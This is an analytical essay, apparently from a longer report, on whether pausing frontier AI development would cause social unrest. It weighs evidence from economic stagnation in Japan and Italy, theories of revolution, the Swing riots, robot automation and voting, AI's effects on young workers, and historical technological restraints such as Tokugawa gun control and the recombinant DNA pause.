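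*Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation*, a reply to an earlier Thiel interview, disputes that technology itself has slowed, arguing that the internet and AI are transforming the economy and that rigid institutions are the real obstacle. This would matter for policy, but the productivity figures would still be weak. Inequality is a bigger problem for Thiel's argument, because productivity slowed even more in France than in the United States, but inequality rose much less there. A slowdown therefore does not have to make a country much more unequal.

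### Japan and Italy

If stagnation destabilizes rich democracies, the effects should be easiest to find in Japan, whose boom ended in the early 1990s, and in Italy, whose economy has hardly grown since about 2000. The figures in the table are rounded and stop before the pandemic.

| | Japan, 1991–2019 | Italy, 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per person | Up by about a quarter | About the same |
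| Homicides per 100,000 people | From about 0.6 to under 0.3 | From about 1.3 to 0.5 |
| People who say most others can be trusted | From about 40% to 35% | From a third to about a quarter |
| Changes of government | The main ruling party lost power in 1993 and 2009 | A new government about every two years |
| Populist parties | One won 20% of the vote in 2012, then split | About half the vote in 2018 |

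Japan is the milder case, partly because its population was aging. Output per working-age adult grew about as fast as in the United States between 1998 and 2019. But real wages hardly rose, and the share of employees in temporary, part-time or other irregular jobs grew from 20% in 1990 to 38% in 2019. After a banking crisis in 1997, yearly suicides rose from about 24,000 to almost 33,000, and stayed above 30,000 until 2011. Recorded crime rose until 2002, then fell by about 80% over the next two decades. Japan's largest postwar protests, in 1960, and its student riots of 1968–69 took place while the economy was growing by at least 10% a year.

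Japan's politics were unsettled but stayed within the constitution. The country had six prime ministers between 2006 and 2012. Sanseito, a nationalist party with the slogan "Japanese First", won about 13% of the vote in the 2025 upper house election. By then growth had been slow for more than thirty years, and prices and the number of foreign residents were both rising.

Japan is also a useful test of Thiel's point about debt. Its government debt rose from about two-thirds of a year's output in 1990 to about two and a half years' output in 2020. The government kept borrowing cheaply because interest rates were close to zero and Japanese savers and the central bank held most of the debt. A country without those advantages might not be able to sustain so much debt, and Japan may find it harder now that interest rates have risen.

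Italy's income per person fell by about a tenth between 2007 and 2014, and in 2011 a panic in the bond market forced out Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi. His replacement, the economist Mario Monti, raised taxes and cut pensions. In European Union polls, trust in the Italian parliament fell from about a third in the early 2000s to about a tenth in 2013. The stagnation has not clearly ended. Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *EU labour productivity rises, but gaps widen across member states* (2026) show that Italian output per worker fell by 0.4% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

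Italy was more violent and its governments fell more often when the economy was growing quickly. Between 1969 and the mid-1980s, left-wing and right-wing terrorists killed about 400 people, including the former prime minister Aldo Moro. Italy had almost fifty governments between 1946 and 1992, about one a year. Between 2001 and 2022 it replaced them about half as often. Many of the earlier changes only reshuffled the same parties, so the count exaggerates the instability of those years, but it provides no evidence that growth kept governments in office.

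### Why populist parties grew

In Italy, the rise of populism tracks the financial crisis more closely than the long slowdown in growth. The Five Star Movement, a new party opposed to the whole political class, won a quarter of the vote in 2013, soon after two recessions and Monti's spending cuts. In the slow but calmer years before 2008, the established coalitions had mostly kept their voters. Earlier research likewise found that far-right parties gain more after banking crises than after ordinary recessions. However, Berlusconi and the Northern League had already broken through in the early 1990s, when corruption trials destroyed the old parties, and Japan's banking crisis produced no comparable movement.

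Slow growth may have made the crisis worse by prolonging it. After a 5% fall in income, an economy growing by 2% a year regains its old level in less than three years, while one growing by 0.5% needs about ten. Voters in the 1930s responded to losses that built up over several years, so slow growth could leave voters with a lasting grievance after a shock that would otherwise have passed quickly.

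Migration explains the politics of some countries where growth does not. The anti-immigration Sweden Democrats won 20.5% of the vote in 2022, although Sweden's economy had grown much faster than Italy's. The share of Swedish residents born abroad had risen from about 11% in 2000 to about 20% by then. In Japan, where few foreigners lived for most of the period of slow growth, anti-immigration politics arrived late. But Friedman would regard hostility to immigrants as one way slow growth does harm, so the two explanations are not entirely separate.

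Inequality explains less of the difference between European countries. Italian inequality changed little between 2000 and 2018, while the populist vote rose sharply. Inequality may matter more in the United States, where productivity rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 but hourly pay rose only 0.7% after inflation. Workers' share of output was the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began measuring it in 1947. This may be why faster American growth since 2019 has not calmed the country's politics, although inflation and the pandemic also contributed.

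Populism's success in Poland is hard to explain by slow growth. The economy had grown every year since 1992 when voters gave the nationalist Law and Justice party a majority in 2015, and the new government soon began to undermine the independence of the courts. A handful of countries is enough to show that populists can win without stagnation, and that a country can stagnate for decades before a populist party gets near power, but not how much each cause contributed.

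### What suffered and what survived

The clearest damage was to people's chances of earning more than their parents. *The Fading American Dream* (Chetty et al., 2017) estimated that about 90% of Americans born in 1940 earned more at thirty than their parents had at a similar age, compared with 50% of those born in 1980. Unequal growth contributed more to this decline than slow growth did. If the economy had grown as fast for the younger group as for the older one, but the gains had still been shared unequally, the figure would have been 62%. If growth had stayed slow but been shared as widely as before, it would have been 80%.

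Trust and party politics also suffered, most of all in Italy, but rich democracies mostly remained peaceful. Western Europe's worst long conflict of the period, in Northern Ireland, began in 1969, before the slowdown, and largely ended in 1998. The American homicide rate was about half as high in 2019 as in 1974. The attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 was a serious attempt to stop a transfer of power, but it failed within hours, and the United States was one of the faster-growing rich democracies.

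No country that was a rich democracy in 1973 has had a state breakdown since. There were about twenty such countries, so fifty years gives roughly 1,000 country-years without one. If the yearly risk of breakdown were *h*, the chance of this record would be (1 − *h*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *h* exceeds about 0.3%. At just under 0.3% a year, a country's risk would still be almost 9% over thirty years, though only 0.6% over two. The uncertainty is greater than this calculation implies, because these countries trade with and protect one another, so their histories are not independent. The record is good evidence that a short spell of slow growth is safe for a rich democracy, but it does not rule out a moderate risk over several decades.

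## Unrest caused by fast technological change

Rich democracies stayed mostly peaceful through fifty years of slow growth, but slowing AI has to be compared with letting it advance as fast as companies can push it. Fast change has caused unrest too. In the 1960s, three American social scientists argued that rapid progress makes societies less stable. Economists have since tested parts of their argument using evidence on threshing machines, industrial robots and, most recently, AI.

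### Winners, losers and broken ties

*Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (Olson, 1963) argued that economic growth makes revolution more likely in poor countries, whereas American officials at the time commonly assumed that growth would protect against it. Growth pulls people out of the families, villages, castes and guilds that gave them a place in society. Some grow rich but find that an older elite still has the offices and the prestige, while others lose their trade or land. Both groups have reason to turn against the existing order, and growing cities make it easier for agitators to reach them.

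Olson also thought rapid growth could make most people poorer for a time, as The American Interest's *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (2006) explains. Investment leaves less to consume now, prices may rise faster than wages, and a minority may take most of the gains. Suppose five families earn 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20, and after a boom they earn 9, 9, 9, 15 and 30. Average income has risen by 20%, but three of the five families, including the middle one, are 10% poorer.

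Olson's examples included Russia before 1917, Cuba before Castro and Czechoslovakia. The American Interest calls his general argument "at least half right" but rejects some of the Czechoslovak evidence, because Olson cited a rising Communist vote in elections that the Communists controlled. The Russian case is ambiguous because the country was growing fast by its own standards but was backward by Germany's, so the revolution can be attributed to either rapid growth or late industrialization. Olson himself quoted the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who blamed the revolution on Russia industrializing too late. The revolution also came in the third year of a disastrous war.

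Olson thought it would be absurd to explain instability by growth alone. He also expected his thesis to fit the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand least well, because their institutions had developed amid constant change. If he was right, the United States, which leads in AI, is among the countries best able to withstand the changes AI brings.

### Mobilization and institutions

*Political Order in Changing Societies* (Huntington, 1968) argues that "modernity breeds stability, but modernization breeds instability". Schools, newspapers and city life make people want more and draw them into politics, a process Huntington called social mobilization. Where parties, courts and legislatures are too weak to handle their demands, riots and coups follow. In one set of figures he used, 50% of countries with literacy below 10% were unstable, compared with 96% of those with literacy between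 25% and 60% and 22% of those above 90%. The lowest group contained only six countries, however, so the figures are weak evidence that instability rises as literacy first increases.

Huntington's evidence on economic growth is less favorable to Olson. One of his tables sorts 53 countries by how fast their income per person grew, mostly in the 1950s, and by deaths from domestic political violence between 1950 and 1962. Counting the countries with at least 10 deaths per million people gives this result:

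| Yearly growth | Countries | With at least 10 deaths per million |
|---|---|---|
| 6% or more | 7 | 0 |
| 4–5.9% | 9 | 3 |
| 2–3.9% | 17 | 4 |
| 1–1.9% | 14 | 7 |
| Under 1% | 6 | 5 |

This finding supports the fear of stagnation less than it first appears to, because fighting also stops growth, and many of the fast-growing countries, such as West Germany, were already fairly rich and peaceful. Among the 34 countries with incomes below $500 per person, the correlation between growth and violence was −0.07, practically zero.

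Huntington concluded that the danger lies in the gap between what people want and what they can get. He expressed it as three ratios:

social frustration = social mobilization ÷ economic development

political participation = social frustration ÷ opportunities for mobility

political instability = political participation ÷ political institutionalization

None of these quantities has a natural unit, so the ratios are only a way of stating the argument. They do show that Huntington's argument only partly supports those who want to slow down, because economic development is in the denominator. If people's wants stay the same, slower development increases frustration. A new technology calms a society if it raises incomes and opens careers, but unsettles it if it raises hopes while closing careers off.

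Huntington's theory has had a mixed record since 1968. In a foreword to a later edition of his book, Francis Fukuyama cites the Iranian revolution of 1978 as a good fit, since the shah had modernized the country faster than its traditional groups would accept. The Soviet Union fits badly, because Huntington had ranked it with the United States and Britain in political development, yet it fell apart in 1991 after more than a decade of weak growth. The weak growth makes the collapse one of the better modern cases for the stagnation argument, although Fukuyama attributes it to a loss of belief in the system.

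### Rising hopes and a sudden fall

James Davies, a political scientist, proposed in 1962 that revolutions are most likely when a long period of improvement ends in a sharp reversal. People come to expect steady gains, and their expectations keep rising for a while after conditions worsen, so the gap between expectations and reality becomes intolerable. His theory is known as the J-curve because the line for actual conditions on a graph climbs and then bends sharply down. Huntington lists downturns of this kind before the revolutions in England in 1688, America in 1775, France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and Egypt in 1952. Olson thought the theory was compatible with his own account of why growth makes revolutions possible, because Davies was explaining when they break out.

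The theory suggests that opponents of a pause could make a stronger case by pointing to disappointed expectations than to stagnation itself. Suppose incomes have grown by 2% a year for so long that everyone expects this to continue. A 5% fall would leave people about 7% below what they expected that year. If growth merely stopped, the same gap would take between three and four years to open, and if growth halved to 1%, it would take about seven years. By then, many people would have lowered their expectations. But if AI had led people to expect 5% growth and they got 2%, the gap would reach 7% in about two and a half years, even though incomes kept rising.

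Davies started with revolutions and looked for the downturns that preceded them, so his cases cannot show how often a sharp reversal leads to revolution. The Great Depression did not lead to one in the United States. Critics also object that discontent does not overthrow a government unless some group can contest control of the state. The turning point is also easy to pick in hindsight. Russia's downturn began with a war that could have toppled the tsar even without disappointed hopes.

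### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The best measured case of technology causing unrest is the Captain Swing riots, which farm laborers in Kent, England, began in August 1830. They were named after a fictional leader whose name was signed to the rioters' threatening letters. The riots spread across 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Rioters often attacked threshing machines, which separate grain from husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine let one worker do the work of five.

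In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) located threshing machines using farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then matched them with the riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without.

That difference could overstate or understate the machines' effect on unrest. Farmers who feared riots may have avoided buying machines, and parishes with machines may have differed in other ways. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument for machine adoption. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines and about half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil. Soil had made no detectable difference to unrest in earlier decades, which makes it less likely that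 wheat districts were simply more rebellious.

With other conditions held constant, going from no heavy soil to all heavy soil lowers the number of recorded machines per parish by 0.034 and the number of riots by 0.218, a ratio of 6.4 riots per machine. The simple comparison gives about 0.4 riots per machine.

The larger figure, 6.4 riots per machine, is hard to take literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, which would imply 0.4 riots per parish from machines alone, more than the actual average of 0.31 from all causes. The margin of error allows an effect half as large. The newspaper records also omit most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them. If the records included about a ninth of the machines everywhere, the estimate falls to about 0.7 riots per actual machine. The machines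 do seem to have increased unrest, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Machines alone were also not enough to cause the riots. The harvest had been poor, news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium, and landowners had enclosed common land where laborers used to keep animals. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compared the outbreak to a wildfire. In the half of parishes nearer to a manufacturing town, where laborers could look for other work, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more land. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive because they could not use the soil method on the smaller samples.

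The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The state was never close to falling, and Parliament widened the right to vote two years later.

The more famous Luddite risings of 1811 to 1816 are weaker evidence, because only some of the violence was a response to new technology. The risings began among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire and spread in 1812 to Yorkshire's cloth finishers and Lancashire's weavers. The government sent thousands of troops and made frame-breaking punishable by death. In Yorkshire and Lancashire, workers attacked new machines that threatened their trades. But the knitting frame had been invented more than two hundred years earlier, and the Nottinghamshire knitters objected mainly to low pay, shoddy goods and employers who hired untrained workers. Trade was also in a slump because war had closed export markets, and bread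 was expensive.

### Robots and votes

Modern workers who lose out to machines are more likely to respond by voting than by burning barns. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied how industrial robots affected elections in western Europe. According to Bocconi University, their regional comparison covers 15 countries from 1993 to 2016. They calculated each region's exposure to robots from its mix of industries before the robots arrived and the pace at which each industry installed them. If a fifth of a region's workers made cars, and carmakers added ten robots per thousand workers, the region's exposure from carmaking would be two robots per thousand workers.

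A region contains winners as well as losers, so *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) also measured each person's exposure. It estimated which jobs each person would probably have held in the labor market before automation, then combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots. If it had used current jobs, a welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a van would have looked safe from robots. People with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for their cultural attitudes and for globalization. In a working paper, Anelli and his colleagues found that more exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics.

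Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 if exposure to robots had not grown in the preceding years. Donald Trump won each of these states by less than 0.8 percentage points, so all three would have gone to Clinton if four in every thousand voters had switched from him to her. Dozens of other influences could also have changed that many votes.

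To rule out local causes, the European working paper used the pace of robot adoption in other countries as an instrument. This doesn't rule out causes that affect the same industry everywhere, such as foreign competition in car parts. Anelli and colleagues regard automation as one cause among many, and Stanig told PsyPost that the decline of labor unions may explain why the anger turned rightward. Colantone added that automation differs from import competition because firms that install robots tend to be successful, so they produce income that a government could tax and spend on the people who lose out (Bocconi University).

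Slow growth, banking crises and migration have all helped populist parties too, and a vote for one is a long way from state breakdown.

### AI and young workers

The clearest sign of disruption from AI so far is among people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to track 3.5 to 5 million American employees. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4%.

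Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment of young people in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them, and base pay has barely changed. The declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks, such as those that depend on textbook knowledge. Where AI mostly assists workers, employment is flat or rising.

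Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not say that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. In a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they added that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring had become more sensitive to the choice of method. However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is not obvious why interest rates or remote work would harm young workers specifically in the jobs that AI can automate.

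Results from other countries are less dramatic. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew up to December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. The study could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. Using a labor force survey, the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work since 2019, but that workers in these occupations have lost or left jobs at almost the same rate as workers in others. These findings are compatible, since an occupation can grow while newcomers struggle to enter it. However, the Bank's comparison starts three years before ChatGPT was released, so some of the added difficulty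 in finding work may not be due to generative AI.

In France, DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports an apparent slowdown in young people's employment and warns that some firms use AI as a cover for layoffs they wanted for other reasons. Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France report, from a survey of about 7,000 firms, that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI at the start of 2026. The firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. An Irish government report, as described by Gizmodo, also found that the adjustment has come mainly through hiring. Findings across the countries are fairly consistent on where the pressure falls but differ on how large it is, and nobody has yet shown how much of it AI caused.

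Theories of revolution give frustrated graduates an importance out of proportion to their numbers. Huntington thought that alienated university graduates prepare revolutions, while people who left school early commit scattered acts of violence. The leaders of the Taiping Rebellion were failed examination candidates. Still, the present situation differs greatly from 1830, when threshing machines took much of the winter income of the largest group of workers in most English counties, and many of them had no other work within reach. Young Americans today have lost openings in some occupations, while their peers have gained jobs in others.

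Political reactions to AI are harder to measure than its effects on jobs. DG Trésor cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk, but we cannot infer from this worry how people will vote. In three survey experiments reported in 2019, the political scientist Baobao Zhang tested whether learning about automation changes workers' political views. Telling American workers about automation convinced them that it threatened jobs, but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Reading about a threat is much milder than losing a career to it, so these experiments cannot rule out a backlash if job losses spread.

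### What to compare a slowdown with

The risk of unrest from slowing AI has to be weighed against the dangers of rapid automation. Speed matters because labor markets can absorb gradual losses. Suppose that AI eliminates 30% of the jobs in an occupation, and that 3% of the workers retire or leave each year. Over ten years, employers could make the whole reduction without laying anyone off. Over three years, departures would cover only 9% of the jobs, and employers would have to cut the other 21% through layoffs. New entrants would find few openings in either case, so a slower pace protects established workers more than graduates.

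However, a pause in frontier AI development would not slow automation as much as it slowed development. The gap for young American workers opened with models that companies had already released, and firms are still learning to use them. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days before the next training step would hardly affect hiring this year. It would help later if it gave schools, unions and governments more time before much stronger systems arrived. If a government would have compensated the people who lost out, a slowdown could also harm them by delaying the income needed to pay for it.

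In rich democracies, the measured harms from fast change are lost jobs and votes for radical parties, which are no closer to state breakdown than the harms from slow growth. Most of the revolutions Olson and Huntington studied took place in poorer countries with weaker institutions. AI could automate work faster and across more occupations than threshing machines or robots did, in which case the unrest from not slowing it down might exceed anything in these studies. Davies's curve suggests the opposite danger, an emergency halt after people have borrowed and made plans in expectation of AI's gains. That danger grows the longer the boom lasts, so an early, gradual slowdown carries less of it than a sudden stop a decade from now.

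## Cases where a technology was deliberately held back

A pause in frontier AI would be a choice, unlike the slow growth of modern Italy or the droughts that economists use to study civil war. Cases in which governments or scientists chose to limit a technology are therefore a more direct guide to the effects of a pause. The longest case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868.

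### What Japan gave up

The Tokugawa family took power after more than a century of civil war and wanted to stop other lords from starting a new war. In 1609 it confiscated the large ships of the western lords, and in 1635 it banned ships that could carry more than about 75 tons of rice. It soon exempted cargo ships, but Japanese people could no longer go abroad, on pain of death. From 1641 the Dutch were the only Europeans allowed to trade with Japan, and they had to stay on a small artificial island at Nagasaki. Trade with China, Korea and the Ryukyu Islands continued.

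The shogunate also controlled guns. Matchlock muskets had reached Japan in the 1540s, and within a generation armies were using them by the thousand. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, writes that Japanese weapons were arguably ahead of Europe's by 1575, but that after 1637 the country gave up guns for more than two hundred years. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Enomoto, writing about Japanese gun control, notes that most English-language accounts of the country's past restrictions draw heavily on Perrin's book.

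Later research contradicts much of the story. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, found that guns were common in villages. Peasants used them to scare off or kill animals that damaged crops, and for most of the period people thought of them as farm tools. In the 1840s, fear of masterless samurai and other drifters made guns into weapons again. Lords also kept muskets in their armories throughout the period.

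But Perrin was right that Japanese guns hardly improved. Most of those in use in 1850 were still matchlocks, which use a smoldering cord to ignite the powder, while European armies had moved on to flintlocks and then to percussion caps and rifles. Japan therefore had a slowdown in weapons technology, not the reversal that Perrin described.

Perrin put great weight on the samurai's dislike of a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman. lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, doubts some of this reasoning and gives a simpler explanation: once the lords could not get firearms, the shogunate had little need to make more of its own.

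Perrin also concluded that the Japanese had shown "a no-growth economy is perfectly compatible with a prosperous and civilized life". Watt, who reviewed the book in *a giant step back* (1979), did not think the events proved this. Watt had good reason to object, because Japan's economy did grow. The population rose to about 30 million by the 1720s, and economic historians estimate that income per person then grew slowly, by well under half a percent a year. Farmers adopted better fertilizers and seeds, and silk and cotton production spread. The shogunate had restricted guns, large ships and foreign contact, but most other techniques continued to improve.

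### How often people revolted

*Cycles and Repertoires of Popular Contention in Early Modern Japan* (White 1993) analyzes 7,664 incidents of social conflict and political protest between 1590 and 1877, or about 27 a year in a country of around 30 million people for most of the period. England, with less than half as many people, had more than 3,000 incidents in little over a year during the Swing riots. The comparison is rough because the two counts use different definitions of an incident, but Tokugawa Japan does not look unusually turbulent.

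White's later book, *Ikki*, is named after the Japanese word for such protests. According to *Review of James W. White's Ikki*, he argued that they grew more frequent because villagers were becoming richer, not because they were desperate. Villagers had more to protect from the tax collector and judged that protest would work. It often did, since lords found it hard to raise taxes, and the money that stayed in the villages helped the economy develop. Hunger also mattered, as some of the largest waves of protest followed the famines of the 1780s and 1830s. Neither explanation involves the slow progress of guns and ships.

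Japan had no large war between the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38, in which tens of thousands of mostly Christian peasants died, and the 1860s. The sixteenth century, when guns were spreading and improving quickly, had been far bloodier. But the restrictions on weapons were not the only reason for the peace. The Tokugawa had already defeated their rivals when they imposed most of the restrictions, and they also made every lord spend much of his time in the capital, Edo, and leave his family there permanently as hostages.

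### Calm at home, weak abroad

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived near Edo with four warships, two of them steam-powered, and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate could not stop him. It signed a treaty when he returned the next year with a larger fleet, and in 1858 it accepted treaties that let foreigners be tried in their own courts and limited its power to set tariffs.

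Opening the country then caused trouble within Japan. Gold cost about five times its weight in silver there and about fifteen times elsewhere, so foreign traders could roughly triple their money by exchanging silver for Japanese gold and selling it abroad. The government debased the gold coinage to stop them, and prices rose steeply. Popular protest was unusually high in the 1860s. Samurai from the southwest, who resented the treaties and had bought modern rifles, overthrew the shogunate in 1868 after a short civil war.

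Japan's slow development of guns plausibly contributed to the shogunate's fall two centuries later, but it did so through foreign power. Japan had fallen behind in weapons, and foreigners used that advantage to impose terms that discredited the government and disrupted the economy. An opponent of slowing AI could cite this as a case of stagnation leading to state breakdown, but there is little sign that the slow development of guns would have brought the shogunate down in the 1860s if no stronger navy had come.

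Inside Japan, the restrictions worked like a strongly enforced arms-control treaty. No lord could gain by building better cannon, so none lost by going without them. But the restrictions did not bind anyone outside Japan. In *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, natezsharpe supports a pause on the most advanced AI work but treats the Tokugawa as a warning about acting alone, because "Isolated restraint often just means falling behind". Tainter had compared unilateral economic slowdown to unilateral disarmament for the same reason.

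Countries could also fall behind without deliberately holding a technology back. China never gave up guns, yet British steamships and artillery defeated it in the Opium War of 1839–42. Japan's lag took a long time to become dangerous. A British frigate entered Nagasaki harbor in 1808 and extorted supplies, but Japan did not sign a treaty under threat until more than two hundred years after the shogunate closed the country. It then caught up quickly by copying other countries, and defeated Russia in 1905. A country that fell behind in AI might have less time to recover, because a rival could use its better models to widen its lead.

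### Hoffman's tournament

The economic historian Philip Hoffman built a model of this kind of competition in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015). Two rulers want a prize worth *P*, such as territory or glory. Each decides whether to fight, which requires a fixed cost *b* for an army and a tax system. Those who fight then choose how many resources to commit. Each unit costs the stronger ruler *c*₁ and the weaker one *c*₂, which is higher if that ruler has more trouble raising taxes. A ruler's chance of winning equals that ruler's share of all the resources committed. If both fight and choose as well as they can,

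total resources = *P* / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

weaker ruler's expected gain = *P* × (*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂))² − *b*

Suppose the prize is 100, the fixed cost is 10, and both rulers pay 1 per unit. Each commits 25 units and has an even chance of winning, so each expects to gain 50 − 25 − 10 = 15, and both fight. If the weaker ruler instead pays 3 per unit, that ruler would expect to lose 3.75 by fighting and so stays out, and the stronger one takes the prize without a war.

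In Hoffman's model, rulers improve their weapons by using them. The more they spend on war, the more chances they have to discover improvements, so innovation continues only while rulers fight often, spend heavily, rely on gunpowder and can copy one another's advances. Western Europe met these conditions for centuries, and Hoffman estimated that the rate of effective fire per French infantryman rose at least sixfold between 1600 and 1750. Japan also met them until the Tokugawa won. Military competition then ended, because no lord was in a position to challenge the Tokugawa and no foreign power was trying to invade. Japan's isolation also cut off most foreign contact, which Seshat's records suggest is how weapons usually spread.

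So the samurai's distaste for guns is largely unnecessary as an explanation. Japan is also a less exact parallel for an AI pause, because peace would have slowed its weapons development even without a policy of restraint.

The model shows why rivals might want to slow down together and why they find it difficult. In the example with equal costs, each ruler expects to gain 15 by fighting, but would get 50 if they split the prize and kept no armies. Yet if one disarmed, the other could pay 10 for an army and take everything, for a gain of 90. An agreement needs a way to detect and punish that move. AI companies also compete for customers, who reward progress in peacetime, so ending a military rivalry would not stop AI development the way it stopped the improvement of Japanese guns.

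Hoffman described a danger from abroad for countries that stop competing. He did not model riots or coups, so we can't infer from his tournament model whether such a country becomes unstable internally.

A country can sometimes give up a weapon unilaterally because it has another weapon to protect it. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in 1969, and an international treaty banned such weapons from 1975. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly expanded its own program, which employed tens of thousands of people. The United States suffered no military defeat as a result because it still had nuclear weapons. natezsharpe similarly argues that this restraint was relatively easy because more effective weapons existed and there was no economic incentive to develop biological ones. Frontier AI lacks a more effective alternative, and developers have an economic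 incentive to build it.

### Four modern restraints

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has collected examples of people holding back from a technology despite its apparent value, which it calls "resisted technological temptations." They include nuclear power, research on cooling the climate by reflecting sunlight, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The table compares nuclear power in the United States with three restraints on biology.

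| Restraint | Duration | What stopped | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 to February 1975, then strict rules | A few kinds of experiment | Other experiments, later synthetic genes |
| Human reproductive cloning | Since 1997 | Attempts to create a cloned baby | Other fertility treatments |
| Genetically modified crops in the European Union | No new approvals from 1998 to 2004, little planting since | Most cultivation, but not imports | Conventional seed, imported feed |
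| New US nuclear reactors | No construction starts from 1978 to 2013 | New plants, but not existing ones | Coal, later natural gas |

Of these cases, AI researchers cite the recombinant DNA pause most. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that moved genes between organisms, such as those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. About 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, the following February and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The US government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later.

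The rules did little harm, partly because scientists found ways around them. By 1978 two teams were racing to make bacteria produce human insulin. Harvard's team was using natural human DNA and had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England, where it failed because of contamination. Genentech built the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines did not cover, and succeeded. Its insulin reached patients in 1982. A rule that covers only one method can push researchers toward another that works just as well, which would also limit both the benefits and the harm of a narrow rule on AI.

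The restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, many governments banned the cloning of people, although the United States never passed a federal law against it. The bans and the controversy also slowed research on cloned human embryos, which scientists hoped would provide tissue for patients. In 2006 and 2007 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Japan found a way to turn ordinary adult cells into stem cells like those from embryos, and much of the field switched to that method. natezsharpe suggests that cloning was easy to resist because people found it repugnant and because any benefit would not appear until a cloned child had grown up. By contrast, AI companies can earn money from a new model within days.

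European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998, after public concern about food safety. They resumed in 2004, but farmers in the European Union still grow only one such crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. In 2014, Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim reviewed 147 studies and found that modified crops raised yields by an average of 22%, with larger gains in poor countries. Europe gave up some of that benefit, but it kept its supply of meat and milk because farmers still feed their animals imported soybeans, most of them genetically modified. The most serious harm may have been to other countries. In 2002, Zambia refused modified maize as food aid during a severe shortage, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe.

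None of the four restrictions led to a significant rise in political violence. The protests that did occur came mostly from people who opposed the technology. European activists tore up experimental crops, and police arrested about 1,400 people who occupied the site of a planned reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire, in 1977. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held angry public hearings in 1976 over Harvard's plans for recombinant DNA research. The restrictions may have reduced conflict a little by giving opponents part of what they wanted. People who would have gained from the technology had much less reason to protest, because few of them knew they would have benefited.

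### More coal instead of nuclear power

The slowdown in nuclear power caused the largest losses of the four cases. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear plants to produce 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but they produced about 20%. Utilities canceled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978, then ordered no more for about thirty years. Stricter regulation and public opposition contributed, but utilities would probably have canceled many of the plants anyway, because interest rates were high, construction costs had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than planners had expected.

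*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the case of nuclear power to argue that stopping a technology does not keep everything else as it was. Opponents of nuclear power did not campaign for coal, but people still wanted more electricity, so utilities burned more coal and the environment suffered. The post takes its title from the technology writer Anslow, who criticized the "propensity to treat technological stagnation as safer than technological acceleration".

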